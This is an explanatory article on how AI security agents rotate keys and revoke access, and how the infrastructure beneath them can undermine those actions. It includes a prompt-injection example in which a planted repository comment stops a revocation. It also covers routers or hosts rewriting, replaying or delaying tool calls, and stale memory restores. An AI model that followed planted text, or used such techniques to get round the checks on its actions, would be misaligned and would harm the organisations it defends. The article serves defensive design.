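# Protecting AI agents' key rotation, access revocation and other sensitive security actions from infrastructure-level manipulation

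## Which agent actions are sensitive, and why

A security agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that investigates security events and acts on them through tools. Companies give these agents work that analysts used to do by hand, such as sorting alerts and tracing break-ins through logs. Increasingly, the agents also end break-ins by replacing passwords, closing accounts or cutting machines off the network. Microsoft's *What is agentic AI in cybersecurity?* defines the field as covering everything from noticing a threat to responding to it, with little human involvement.

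Most of the risk comes from the actions an agent takes in response to an alert. Closing the wrong account stops whatever depended on it, whereas misreading an alert wastes a few hours of an analyst's time. The agent also runs on computers, networks and services that other people administer, and some of those people, or an intruder with their access, may be able to change what the agent does without touching the model.

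### From alert to executed command

A security agent works in a loop. When a detection system raises an alert, ordinary software around the model puts the alert's text into the model's input, along with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its parameters, such as "disable account" and the account's name. The software reads the call, attaches a credential and sends the request to the system that can execute it. The software then adds the reply to the model's input, and the model outputs another call or stops.

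The model only produces text. A request gains authority when the software attaches a credential, which is anything that proves to a system who is asking. Credentials include passwords, keys (secret values with which software encrypts data or signs messages) and tokens (strings that a login service issues for a limited time so that a program need not log in again at every request). Permissions attach to an identity, a named entry in the organisation's directory that can stand for a person, a program or an agent. A program's identity is usually a service account. The interfaces through which an organisation changes its systems, identities and permissions make up its control plane, while the data plane carries ordinary traffic.

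What an agent can do depends on whose credential the software attaches to its actions. In Security Copilot, Microsoft's set of AI tools for security teams, an agent can have its own identity or run on an existing user's account. Microsoft says an agent running on a user's account inherits that user's access and permissions while it is active, so one on an administrator's account can do what the administrator can. Microsoft also warns that if nobody has settled which identity an agent acts under, the logs may record the tool call without making clear who authorised it.

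### A leaked database password

For example, a company might have a nightly sales-reporting program that runs under its own service account and uses a password to log in to the orders database. A developer accidentally pastes that password into a public code repository, and the database later records a login from an address nobody recognises. The security agent must replace the password and revoke the program's service account, because an intruder who found the password may also have obtained the account's tokens.

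Key rotation replaces a credential of any kind, such as a password, with a new one and makes the old one unusable. Access revocation, such as closing off an account, ends an identity's permissions, sessions and tokens before they would expire. The exposure window is the time during which a compromised credential still works, and it stays open until the agent has finished both actions.

### What one wrong execution does

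A sensitive action creates, removes or changes authority, or destroys evidence or keys, so one wrong execution can cause wide or lasting harm. Key rotation and access revocation are both sensitive, and a security agent may have tools for several other such actions.

A rotation can fail in two ways. If the old password stops working before the reporting program has the new one, the program stops. If the new password goes into service but the old one still works, the intruder keeps access to the database even though the incident ticket is marked "resolved". Destroying a key is worse, because data encrypted with it becomes unreadable, including backups, unless another copy of the key survives. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* uses deleting a secret from Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for keys and passwords, as its example of an action that nobody can completely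 undo.

Revoking the wrong identity's access stops everything that relied on it, which for an old service account may be a dozen programs nobody has listed. Disabling an account locks out its owner, and disabling administrators' accounts during a break-in locks out the people defending the system. Isolating a machine cuts its network connections, which contains an infected laptop but, if the wrong machine is isolated, can leave everyone unable to use the orders database. Administrators can reverse the last two actions, but they can't recover the hours of service lost in the meantime. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that an administrator can enable a disabled user account or release a device from containment once the investigation is over.

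Wrongly granting access breaks nothing, so nobody complains. Whoever holds that access may use it to create more accounts, which remain when someone eventually removes the original grant. A policy change has the same effect on a larger scale, because one rule governs many identities. Microsoft advises that agents should never independently create exemptions from Azure Policy, its rule system for cloud resources, "even temporarily".

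Switching off a log removes the means of noticing any of the other actions, though it does no visible damage itself. Deleting the log destroys the evidence of actions that have already happened.

### Ranking an action

Five questions help separate sensitive actions from ordinary ones: whether someone can fully undo the action, how many systems it reaches, whether it creates authority that outlives the task, whether it can disable the safeguards that watch the agent itself, and what harm waiting could cause. The following comparison applies these questions to four things the agent might do about the leaked password, one of which is routine.

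| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Creates authority? | Can disable safeguards? | Cost of an hour's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database's login records | Nothing to undo | One set of records | No | No | A slower investigation |
| Replace the leaked password | Only by restoring a password the intruder knows | Every program that uses the password | Yes, a new working credential | Not directly | The intruder keeps reading the database |
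| Revoke the service account | Mostly; interrupted jobs do not come back | Every system the account can enter | No | Yes, if the account also runs monitoring | The intruder keeps the account's access |
| Delete the database's audit log | No, unless a copy exists elsewhere | Every later investigation | No | Yes | None |

Adding these answers up into a score would be a mistake. Deleting the audit log is dangerous and never urgent, so a company loses nothing by allowing only people to do it. Key rotation and access revocation are harder to handle because they are both dangerous and urgent.

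AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Microsoft both publish tiers for agent actions. Under AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit human approval. Under these tiers, an agent can read the login records on its own but needs approval to delete the log. Rotation most likely needs approval too. The revocation, which an administrator can largely reverse, could require either notification or approval.

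A companion text, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets a stricter baseline. Agents can read data without approval, but even a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and higher-risk operations such as data deletion need stricter approval. Under this baseline, an agent would need a reviewer to disable even one account, whereas the three tiers might let it do so alone.

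Microsoft classifies agent actions by how reversible they are and by their "blast radius", meaning how far their effects reach. An agent may carry out an easily reversed action with a low radius on its own. It needs approval if the action is easily reversed but has a medium radius, or is hard to reverse but has a low one. If the action is hard to reverse and has a medium or high radius, the agent may only suggest it, and a person carries it out. Microsoft puts secret and credential operations in this last group, along with role assignment changes, so a person would rotate the database password. Later in the same guidance, however, Microsoft asks only for explicit approval and an audit log entry when an agent writes to Key Vault. Either way, a person is involved in changing the password. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, written for software pipelines on GitHub,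 is similarly strict. It rates access to production secrets as critical, as it does production deployment, and requires explicit reviewers and audit evidence.

Microsoft's grid, however, has no entry for actions that are easy to reverse but have far-reaching effects. Disabling a widely used service account and isolating a central server are both such actions, and they are the measures defenders most want to automate.

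### When refusing does harm

Neither company's tiers account for the harm that delay can cause. This matters when a reviewer is asleep. AWS recommends that an unanswered request go to a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default, "typically blocking the operation". Blocking is safe when the action is deleting a log, but blocking the revocation leaves an intruder inside with a working account, even though the agent has obeyed its rules.

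The harm caused by a delay is harder to measure. Microsoft argues that attackers move between identities, devices and cloud resources faster than human teams can sort alerts, and that every second of delay helps the attackers. Blackpoint Cyber (2026), a company that monitors other firms' systems, claims to contain attacks on user accounts in less than two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds. Both firms sell fast response, and Blackpoint's figures are self-reported. Still, longer delays almost certainly do more harm, and a reviewer who takes half an hour to answer makes the exposure window at least fifteen times as long as Blackpoint's claimed average.

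A company can avoid part of the dilemma by splitting the response. The agent could immediately disable the service account and lock the database login, because an administrator can restore both, then wait for approval before deleting the account or destroying a key. If the alarm was false, the company would lose one night's sales report. This works less well for an account that a hospital ward or payment system depends on, because even a short, reversible outage may be worse than the intrusion.

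### What agents may do today

Vendors divide these actions between software and people roughly as that reasoning suggests. Software, often running unattended, applies containment that people can reverse, while people make most of the lasting changes to authority.

Microsoft Defender XDR, which monitors a company's devices, mail and accounts, has had automatic attack disruption since 2023. It isolates devices, disables compromised accounts and blocks malicious addresses within set policies. A security agent would hold the same powers, whether or not Defender uses a language model for a particular decision. Despite its name, the "Semi" automation level for device groups still allows attack disruption without manual approval, according to Microsoft. To exclude a group, an administrator must choose "no automated response", which Microsoft recommends only for a limited number of devices.

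Blackpoint's agent contains account attacks by itself when confidence is high, while human analysts oversee it and handle escalations. The company calls this the first generally available autonomous response capability, which seems inconsistent with Defender's record. SailPoint, which sells identity management software, lets customers choose remediation ranging from one-click access revocation to fully automated policy enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *SailPoint adds AI agent discovery, temporary access and compliance automation* (2026). SailPoint's technology chief calls it "a fantasy" that an administrator will approve access for agents that make 10,000 tool calls a second. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the volume of routine calls supports it. His argument is much weaker for revocations, which should be rare.

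Other products give their agents less authority. Microsoft states that none of the six Security Copilot agents in its preview release takes an action that people cannot undo. The vulnerability agent assembles a group of patches but does not apply them, and three triage agents change the status of alerts or incidents, which an analyst can easily change back. Changing the status back does not undo the delay, however. If an agent wrongly closes the alert about the leaked password and an analyst reopens it a week later, the closure has had the same effect as refusing to revoke the password for that week.

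Microsoft Perception, announced on 17 November 2026, includes agents that attack, investigate and repair. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that its automated playbooks can start when an incident meets a customer's conditions, but that the customer's team must approve high-impact actions. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the project's Guardian Agents, which monitor other AI agents and restrict their access when they detect risky behaviour, so one agent's mistake can revoke another's authority.

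Microsoft Entra, the directory in which many organisations keep their identities, has the strictest limits on what agents may do. Microsoft bars agent identities from the roles of Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator, and from permissions that would let them manage all applications or control all user accounts. Even an administrator cannot consent to these permissions on an agent's behalf. Microsoft's reason is that such powers are meant for a human administrator "with careful intent", while an unrestrained agent could quickly delete users or change security settings. Agents can still be given the roles of Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which also carry considerable power.

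The ban also does not apply to all software that can disable an account. On a company's own Windows network, Defender's sensor runs on the domain controller, the server that stores the network's identities, and by default acts as LocalSystem, a built-in operating system account. Whoever controls that server also controls the authority the sensor uses.

Researchers have gone further than the vendors. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, built a prototype in which language-model agents decide on requests for access and enforce the decision without a person. Software at the entrance to a protected resource intercepts each request and passes it to an orchestrating agent. That agent consults "core" agents for identity, certificates and threats. If any core agent answers no, the system refuses immediately, and it can revoke a certificate or isolate a session as well. If none refuses,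 five supporting agents give their views, and the system computes a trust score

$$T = \frac{\sum_i c_i s_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the trust that agent $i$ reports, from 0 to 1, and $c_i$ is its own stated confidence. Access follows if $T$ reaches a threshold for the zone in which the resource lies. Re-evaluation continues during the session, so the system can also revoke access that it has already allowed.

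Roy and colleagues report 95.0% accuracy on representative cases in their testbed, or about one wrong decision in twenty. They also argue that a compromised agent can at worst deny service and can never allow access unilaterally. Both parts of that claim seem to understate the risk. Denying service may include revoking a certificate, which is itself a sensitive action. And although no supporting agent can override a core agent's refusal, a single compromised one can raise the average above the threshold for access. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and five agents each report trust of 0.5 with confidence of 0.5. Then $T = 0.5$ and the system refuses access. If one of the five instead reports 1 for both, $T$ rises to about 0.67 and the system allows access. A compromised orchestrator would not need to change the average, since it passes the final decision to the software at the entrance.

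### Misleading the model and tampering beneath it

An attacker who wants to keep the service account active can use prompt injection, which means placing instructions or false claims in material that the model will read. The agent will probably read the code repository where the password leaked, so the attacker might plant a comment there claiming that the account belongs to a test system and that security has already dealt with the alert. If the comment misleads the model, the agent won't make the revocation call.

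Infrastructure-level manipulation is interference by whoever controls the host, hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer), network, storage or intermediary services the agent depends on. For example, the model may read an accurate alert and issue the correct call to revoke access, but whoever controls the host can discard the call and return a message that the revocation succeeded.

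AWS and Microsoft mainly address the planted comment. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* says that code, never the model, must decide when a person reviews an action, because a hostile prompt could otherwise bypass the review. AWS adds that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content must not make the final decision about risk. Both recommendations are good, but they assume that nobody has tampered with the code or the data it reads.

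A sample workflow in Microsoft's GitHub guidance illustrates the assumption. It reads a risk rating from a file that accompanies the agent's plan. If the rating is "low", the plan runs without approval; otherwise it waits for a person. A planted comment could lead the model to write "low" instead of "high". Anyone who can alter the stored file could make the same change after the model has finished, and improving the model would not prevent it.

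Some attacks tamper with infrastructure to manipulate the model's input. Security Copilot agents, for example, keep analysts' feedback in memory and apply it on later runs, and an administrator controls who may contribute. An attacker can get a false statement into that memory by deceiving an authorised analyst, or by writing it there directly if they control the storage. In the second case, the model receives the result of infrastructure tampering as ordinary input.

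The infrastructure beneath an agent can also undo a revocation without an attacker tampering with it. Microsoft warns Defender customers about routines that regularly check that all active employees have enabled accounts. If Defender disables an account in response to an attack, such a routine, working as intended, may re-enable it before the attack is over.

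## How key rotation and access revocation work, and how they fail

Key rotation and access revocation each involve a series of changes to several systems, which different teams may run. Someone who controls the infrastructure beneath a security agent can therefore often make either process fail by interfering with a single step. Some steps also fail without an attacker.

### Replacing a password

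To replace the leaked password for the orders database, the agent (or a tool it calls) creates a new password, distributes it to the programs that need it and tests it. It then switches those programs to the new password, disables the old one and confirms that the database rejects it.

AWS's *Lambda rotation functions* describes a version of this procedure for Secrets Manager, Amazon's cloud store for passwords and keys. Secrets Manager keeps several versions of each password and uses labels to mark which one is current. A small program called a rotation function works through four steps:

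1. It generates a random password and stores it as a new version labelled AWSPENDING. Programs that request the password still receive the old version, labelled AWSCURRENT.
2. It changes the password in the database to match the pending version.
3. It tests the pending version by using it to log in to the database.
4. It moves the AWSCURRENT label to the new version. Secrets Manager labels the old version AWSPREVIOUS and keeps it.

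If the database has one user for the reporting program, step 2 overwrites the old password, so no separate step is needed to disable it. But between steps 2 and 4, usually a matter of seconds, a program that requests the current password receives one that no longer works.

AWS also offers alternating-users rotation, which avoids that interruption. The rotation function clones the database user, gives the clone a new password and directs programs to the clone. The original user keeps its old password until the next rotation. Leaving the old password active is convenient for routine changes but dangerous after a leak, because all four steps succeed while the intruder's password still works. The agent would have to rotate twice or disable the original user.

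None of the four steps checks that the old password no longer works. Even if it doesn't, an intruder who is already connected may stay connected, because databases generally check a password only when a connection opens. Someone also has to close the open connections.

The rotation function can change passwords in both the store and the database, which makes it attractive to an attacker. AWS warns of a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone who lacks permission to do something tricks a program that has permission into doing it. Before changing anything, the function should therefore check that the current password works and that the current and pending versions name the same user and database server. These checks would catch a careless redirection, but not one by someone who can edit both versions in the store, because the two would still match.

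An attacker could use AWS's safeguards to prevent a rotation. The rotation function stops if the current password is invalid, so an intruder who can change the leaked password could block its replacement. Secrets Manager also returns an error if an AWSPENDING label remains from an unfinished rotation. Someone who can write labels could leave one there and block every later attempt.

### The overlap period and Cloudflare's outage

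Many rotations include an overlap period, when both the old and new credentials work, so that every program has time to switch. In a routine rotation the overlap does little harm and can last for days, but after a leak it gives an attacker more time to use the old credential.

In March 2025, Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, ended the overlap between an old and a new credential too early. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) gives the company's account. Cloudflare's storage service, R2, has a gateway program that uses a credential to log in to the storage systems behind it. At 19:49 UTC, engineers created a new credential and left the old one working. At 20:19, they ran two commands to install the new credential in the gateway but omitted the parameter that selects the production environment, so both commands installed it in a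 different copy of the gateway. At 20:37, the engineers deleted the old credential, which the production gateway was still using.

Nothing seemed wrong for an hour, but from 21:38 to 22:45 every write to R2 and about 35% of reads failed. The engineers suspected that the new credential was spreading too slowly, so they created and deployed another, again without the parameter. They found the mistake at 22:36 by looking through the production gateway's release history. Customers' logs arrived up to 70 minutes late, which would have hampered anyone investigating a break-in at the time.

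Jones attributes the outage to human error, but an AI agent could omit the same parameter. Someone controlling the agent's host could also remove the parameter from a correct command, and the result would look like an ordinary mistake.

The delay before the outage was also a security problem, because the old credential evidently kept working for about an hour while its deletion spread through the storage systems. If the credential had leaked, an intruder could have used it during that hour, when the engineers believed the rotation was complete.

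Cloudflare now records the last characters of the credential ID that the gateway uses, and engineers must match them against the storage systems' logs before deleting the old credential. Rotations also go through release software that enforces the choice of environment, and the written procedure now requires at least two people to validate the changes. The log check would have caught the 21 March mistake, but it would be less useful against an attacker who can write to the logs.

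### Signing and encryption keys

An old password is useless once the database rejects it, but old signing and encryption keys still have uses because existing documents and data depend on them.

The owner of a signing key pair signs with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. To rotate the pair, the owner distributes the new public key before starting to sign with the new private key. The old public key has to remain available so that people can check older signatures. If the old private key is stolen, the thief can therefore sign a document today and date it last year, and the signature will still pass the check.

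*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how the reason for revoking a key affects whether its earlier signatures can be trusted. If an organisation revokes a key because its owner has left, recipients may reasonably accept everything signed before the revocation date. But if someone has compromised the private key, the organisation must assess whether the earlier signatures are still valid.

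An encryption key is even harder to retire. The company can encrypt new data with a new key, but it needs the old one to read old data, and Barker and Barker advise keeping copies of decryption keys until nobody needs the data. Rotating a stolen encryption key does not protect data already encrypted with it. The company has to re-encrypt that data with the new key, and the thief can still read any copies taken earlier.

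Whoever rotates a key also needs to know who uses it. Barker and Barker require an inventory of all long-term keys, which should list each key's owner, application and expiry date. They note that people often install certificates (signed statements of who owns a public key) without recording where they are, which leads to significant outages when the certificates expire or someone must replace them urgently. An agent that relies on this inventory also depends on whoever can edit it. If somebody deletes the reporting program's entry, the agent may replace the password without updating the program.

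The draft would become the sixth revision of NIST's guidance. The comment period ran until February 2026, according to NIST's *Key Management* page. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* advises following the fifth revision, from 2020, until NIST finishes the sixth.

### Revoking the service account

To revoke the service account's access, the agent disables the identity, ends its sessions, cancels its tokens and notifies the services that depend on it. Reviewers' earlier approvals for the account may also need to be cancelled.

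Disabling the identity stops new logins but may not end existing sessions. According to WorkOS's *How to implement OIDC back-channel logout, and why almost nobody has*, an application typically checks access once, at login, and then accepts the session until it expires. If the IT department disables the account an hour later, the application still accepts the session.

A program usually presents an access token with each request. It may also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets it obtain new access tokens. Cancelling only the access token does little to stop an intruder who also has the refresh token.

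Many services check access tokens offline. The login service writes an expiry time into each token and signs it. A service that receives the token checks the signature with the login service's public key, then reads the expiry time. The check is fast and works even when the login service is down, because the receiving service doesn't contact it. The drawback is that revoking a token doesn't change its contents. If the login service issues a token at 10:14 and records a revocation at 10:15, the token still has a valid signature and a future expiry time, so services that check it offline will accept it until it expires.

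The agent should cut off a compromised account before rotating any secret that the account can fetch. Suppose an intruder has copied the service account token that a reporting program uses to fetch the database password from a store. If the agent rotates the password first, the intruder can use the token to fetch the new one. The agent should first make sure that the old account can no longer access the store, then create the new password and give the reporting program a new identity with which to fetch it. The program can't run in the meantime, but a late sales report does little harm.

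### Calculating the exposure window

Suppose the leak happens at minute 0 and the revocation takes effect at minute 15. Just before minute 15, the intruder obtains an access token that lasts 60 minutes. If services check it offline, it works until minute 75. More generally, if revocation takes effect after $r$ minutes and access tokens last $L$ minutes, the longest possible window is

$$W_{\text{offline}} = r + L = 15 + 60 = 75 \text{ minutes}$$

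Four fifths of that window comes after the revocation. Cutting the token lifetime from 60 minutes to 10 would shorten the window by fifty minutes, far more than making the agent respond five minutes faster. With shorter lifetimes, however, programs must contact the login service more often, and even a brief outage there would stop them working.

Services can instead check at every request whether the token is still valid. The remaining delay is then the time $d$ that the revocation takes to reach the system answering those checks:

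$$W_{\text{per-request}} = r + d = 15 + d \text{ minutes}$$

If that takes one minute, the window is 16 minutes. But $d$ can be longer. Cloudflare's first visible failures came 61 minutes after it deleted its old credential. If $d$ were that long, the window would be 76 minutes, slightly longer than with the offline check.

A service that checks for revocation on every request must also decide what to do when the check gets no answer. Someone who can block the network can stop legitimate work if the service refuses the request, or defeat the revocation if the service allows it.

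A revocation signal is a message telling services to stop accepting a session or token before it expires. If the signal takes $s$ minutes to arrive and the service acts on it immediately, the token stops working after $s$ or $L$ minutes, whichever is shorter. The following table compares these arrangements.

| How services handle tokens | Longest use after revocation | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
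| Offline check, 60-minute tokens | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Offline check, 10-minute tokens | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Check at every request, one-minute propagation delay | 1 minute | 16 minutes |
| Offline check, 60-minute tokens, signal after 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Offline check, 60-minute tokens, attacker blocks the signal | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |

These figures cover only the service account, and they assume the agent has cancelled the refresh token. The leaked password has a separate window, which ends once the database rejects the password and someone has closed any connections opened with it.

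### Shared revocation signals

Companies often use services run by other companies, so a revocation signal may have to pass from one organisation to another. API Evangelist, a site that covers interface standards, gives the example of a token valid for an hour whose owner loses their job after forty minutes. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, provides a channel for telling other services about such events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the messages. Both became final specifications on 2 September 2025. Tulshibagwale (2025) writes in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that tens of companies worked on them for more than six years.

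*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event. A "session revoked" message identifies its sender, its intended receiver and the session, and may include the reason for the revocation and when it happened. A "credential change" message reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so it can be used for service accounts. In the specification's sample messages, the sender issues the message 168 seconds after the revocation. This figure is illustrative rather than measured, but a delay of that length would give the 18-minute window in the table.

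CAEP tells the receiving service about an event, but the service decides how to respond and doesn't have to cut off access. CAEP's standard list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not API keys (long-lived strings that identify a program to a service), so sender and receiver would have to agree on an entry for them. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for session revocation, credential changes and changes in device compliance, but a product doesn't have to support all three.

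Someone who controls the network or the receiving server can also discard the message. The framework lets senders and receivers test their channel, as Tulshibagwale notes, and such a test should expose a complete blockage. But an attacker who drops a single message and lets the test messages through may escape notice. Short token lifetimes limit the damage from a lost message, so they are worth keeping even where services exchange signals.

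It is also unclear how quickly companies will adopt the standard. Back-channel logout, an older OpenID standard for ending sessions that applications have already opened, was finalized in 2022, but WorkOS says almost nobody implements it.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a chat agent that the software company Salesloft provides for its customers' websites. They gave Drift access to customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records.

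Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the theft to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the intruder accessed between March and June. The intruder later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. Although Drift was a chat agent, no AI agent caused the theft. The intruder did not need to mislead one, because controlling the service that stored the tokens was enough.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They conclude that the intruder, who searched the stolen data for passwords and AWS keys, mainly wanted more credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, but not until 20 August, after the known thefts.

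According to a timeline published by Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, the intruder logged in to the company's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so revoking access 15 minutes after the copying began would have been too late.

Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, three days after the revocation. It found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help, and rotated them between 26 and 29 August. The tokens were exposed for nine to twelve days after the export, though Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving them. Revoking Drift's access to Salesforce had no effect on these tokens, because the intruder already had the text containing them.

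The first revocation also missed some of Drift's own tokens. Investigators initially thought only the Salesforce connection was affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts with them on 9 August. Google then revoked those tokens, nearly three weeks after the intruder used them. Salesloft could invalidate the tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke the keys themselves at each outside service.

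Workday, a business software company and another victim, also learned of the theft on 23 August. It disconnected Drift, invalidated Drift's tokens and began checking which of its own suppliers used Drift.

Okta, which sells identity software, cites the theft as evidence that companies need shared revocation signals. It argues that the problem was "a missing protocol" rather than slow delivery. This seems overstated, since CAEP became final less than two weeks after the revocation and Cappalli, who co-wrote it, works at Okta. A signal could have given Cloudflare three more days to look for the exposed API tokens. It could not have prevented the known thefts from Salesforce, which happened before Salesloft revoked anything, so faster detection would have helped more.

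### Interfering with individual steps

An attacker who controls the right infrastructure could cause similar failures deliberately. The table below lists what the attacker might gain at each step of key rotation and access revocation.

| Step | Suppressing or delaying it | Substituting a key or target | Restoring an old state | Aiming it at defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the new credential | The leaked password remains in use | The attacker knows the new password | A leftover pending version blocks rotation | An administrator's password begins an unnecessary rotation |
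| Distribute it | Programs still need the old password | Programs receive the attacker's password or server address | Programs go back to the old password | Defenders' tools receive a useless password |
| Test it | The rotation stalls, or a faulty password goes into use | The test passes on the wrong database | An old success hides a new failure | Repeated failed logins may lock defenders' accounts |
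| Switch users over | The overlap grows longer | Users move to a password the attacker knows | The "current" label returns to the old version | Defenders' tools lose database access |
| Disable the old credential | The leaked password still works | A healthy credential stops working instead | A restored backup revives the leaked password | Defenders cannot log in |
| Confirm that it fails | Nobody notices that it still works | The test tries a different, dead password | An old refusal passes as a new one | Little, unless failed logins lock an account |
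| Disable the identity | New logins continue | The agent closes a harmless account | The account becomes active again | Defenders cannot log in |
| End its sessions | The intruder stays logged in | Another user's session ends | A restored session list revives the session | Investigators lose their sessions |
| Cancel its tokens | The intruder keeps using or renewing them | The intruder's token stays valid | An old revocation list omits the token | Response tools stop working |
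| Notify dependent services | Services accept the token until it expires | The notice names the wrong session | An old notice hides the latest change | Connected services shut defenders out |

Substituting a password at the start of a rotation is especially effective because every later step can succeed. The database accepts the new password, the reporting program runs and the old password fails, while the attacker logs in with the new one. The attacker could also get in by copying the real password from the memory of the host that generates it. Generating the password inside a trusted execution environment, an area the processor protects from being read or altered by the host's software, can keep the host from choosing or seeing the password while it is being generated.

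The equivalent target during revocation is the login service's public key. Each service uses its own copy of this key to check tokens without contacting the login service. If an attacker replaces that copy with their own key, the service will accept tokens the attacker signs, with any expiry date. Neither disabling the account at the login service nor shortening the lifetime of genuine tokens will block these forged tokens.

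Delays are harder to recognise as attacks. Cloudflare's storage systems took about an hour to act fully on a deletion without anyone interfering, so an attacker who delayed a deletion by an hour might leave no unusual signs. Restoring an old state can also look innocent. If the database stores its users' passwords in its own tables, an administrator who restores last week's backup to repair damaged data may also restore the leaked password.

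An attacker can use an agent's real authority to revoke the defenders' access. Suppose the agent correctly asks to disable the reporting program's account, and an attacker controlling an intermediary service replaces the account name with the incident team lead's. The identity system receives a valid request from an authorised agent during a real incident. Shared signals would then spread the wrong revocation to every connected service within minutes. A company can prepare by keeping a few emergency administrator accounts that the agent has no permission to disable.

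## Where infrastructure can alter an agent's action

The request to revoke the reporting program's service account depends on many systems besides the agent. An alert feed prompts the request, stored memory provides context, and a model service, often reached through a router, generates the action. The agent's host and a tool server then pass the request to the identity service, relying on a network and clocks that other people may run.

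### From the alert to the model

The alert about the leaked password comes from a detection system that the company or an outside vendor runs. Whoever operates it can read the alerts and learn what the defenders have noticed. They can also change the account name in an alert, or replay an old alert so that the agent closes an uncompromised account. Withholding the alert is simpler and harder to notice, because the agent then has no reason to investigate.

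An outsider has less control over what an agent reads than someone who controls the infrastructure. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a threat analysis for agents that manage servers, includes an attacker who controls one program and writes misleading text into its log. The agent may read that text, but the attacker can't remove contradicting entries from other logs.

The agent may also consult notes from earlier incidents, such as a record of which program uses which account. The storage administrator can read, edit or delete these notes. Encrypting and signing them prevents undetected edits, but the administrator can still restore an older copy because its signature remains valid. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that even software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) must guard against a host that restores old saved data. If the agent recorded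 on Monday that an intruder was using the service account, restoring Sunday's copy would make the account appear uncompromised.

The agent's host then sends the alert and the notes to the model service as a prompt. The provider of that service can read the prompt, change the model's output, return an old response or refuse to answer. The 2026 router studies mostly assume that the provider is honest. A company could run the model itself, but it would have to trust its own administrators instead.

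### Why encryption does not stop a router

Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that offers models from several providers at one address. Companies use routers to keep their keys in one place, reduce costs and switch models when one fails.

The agent's connection to the router uses transport layer security (TLS), the encryption behind secure websites. TLS confirms that the agent has reached the router named in its settings and stops anyone on the network between them from reading or altering the traffic. The router decrypts the request and opens a separate TLS connection to the provider. When the response arrives, the router decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the agent.

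The router's connections to the agent and the model provider are both encrypted, but the router can read everything that passes through it, including any passwords in the prompt or tool results. It can also change the account name in a tool call, withhold the response or return one it saved earlier. With TLS, the agent can verify only that the response came from the router, so stricter certificate checks would not reveal whether the router had altered or replayed it.

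The agent has no proof that the tool call came from the model. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider sign the parts of a response that the agent will execute, so that software beside the agent can check them. The prototype rejected every altered response, accepted every genuine one, and increased response time by 0.0167%. But the scheme needs the provider's cooperation, and *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider offers such a guarantee. Xie and colleagues instead run the router's message handling inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which requires nothing new from the provider.

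A router may also forward requests to another router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of Liu and colleagues' study, repeats their example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller gets it from an aggregator, which uses the OpenRouter service, and OpenRouter contacts the company hosting the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but all four can read and change the traffic.

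Running a router in-house removes the outside operator but leaves the company with a valuable target to defend. *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy that imitated LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. Attackers sent it code designed to collect credentials from secret stores, including Azure Key Vault, and return them in the router's ordinary replies. A monitor looking for unusual outbound connections would have missed the theft. LiteLLM itself had a flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

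### How a correct decision becomes a wrong action

A model's response to the alert contains an explanation for people and a tool call for software to execute. Luo and colleagues stress that the agent executes the call it receives, whether or not the model produced it. An altered call may target a monitoring program's account while the explanation still describes disabling the reporting program's account. The agent's records would then attribute the altered call to the model.

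The agent's host offers even more control than the router. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes an infrastructure operator who controls the hypervisor and can read and modify unprotected memory. Such an operator could copy the agent's credential and send requests without involving the model. The operator could also do harm just by controlling when programs run. If the operator paused the agent for twenty minutes after it decided to revoke the account, the agent would carry out the correct decision too late.

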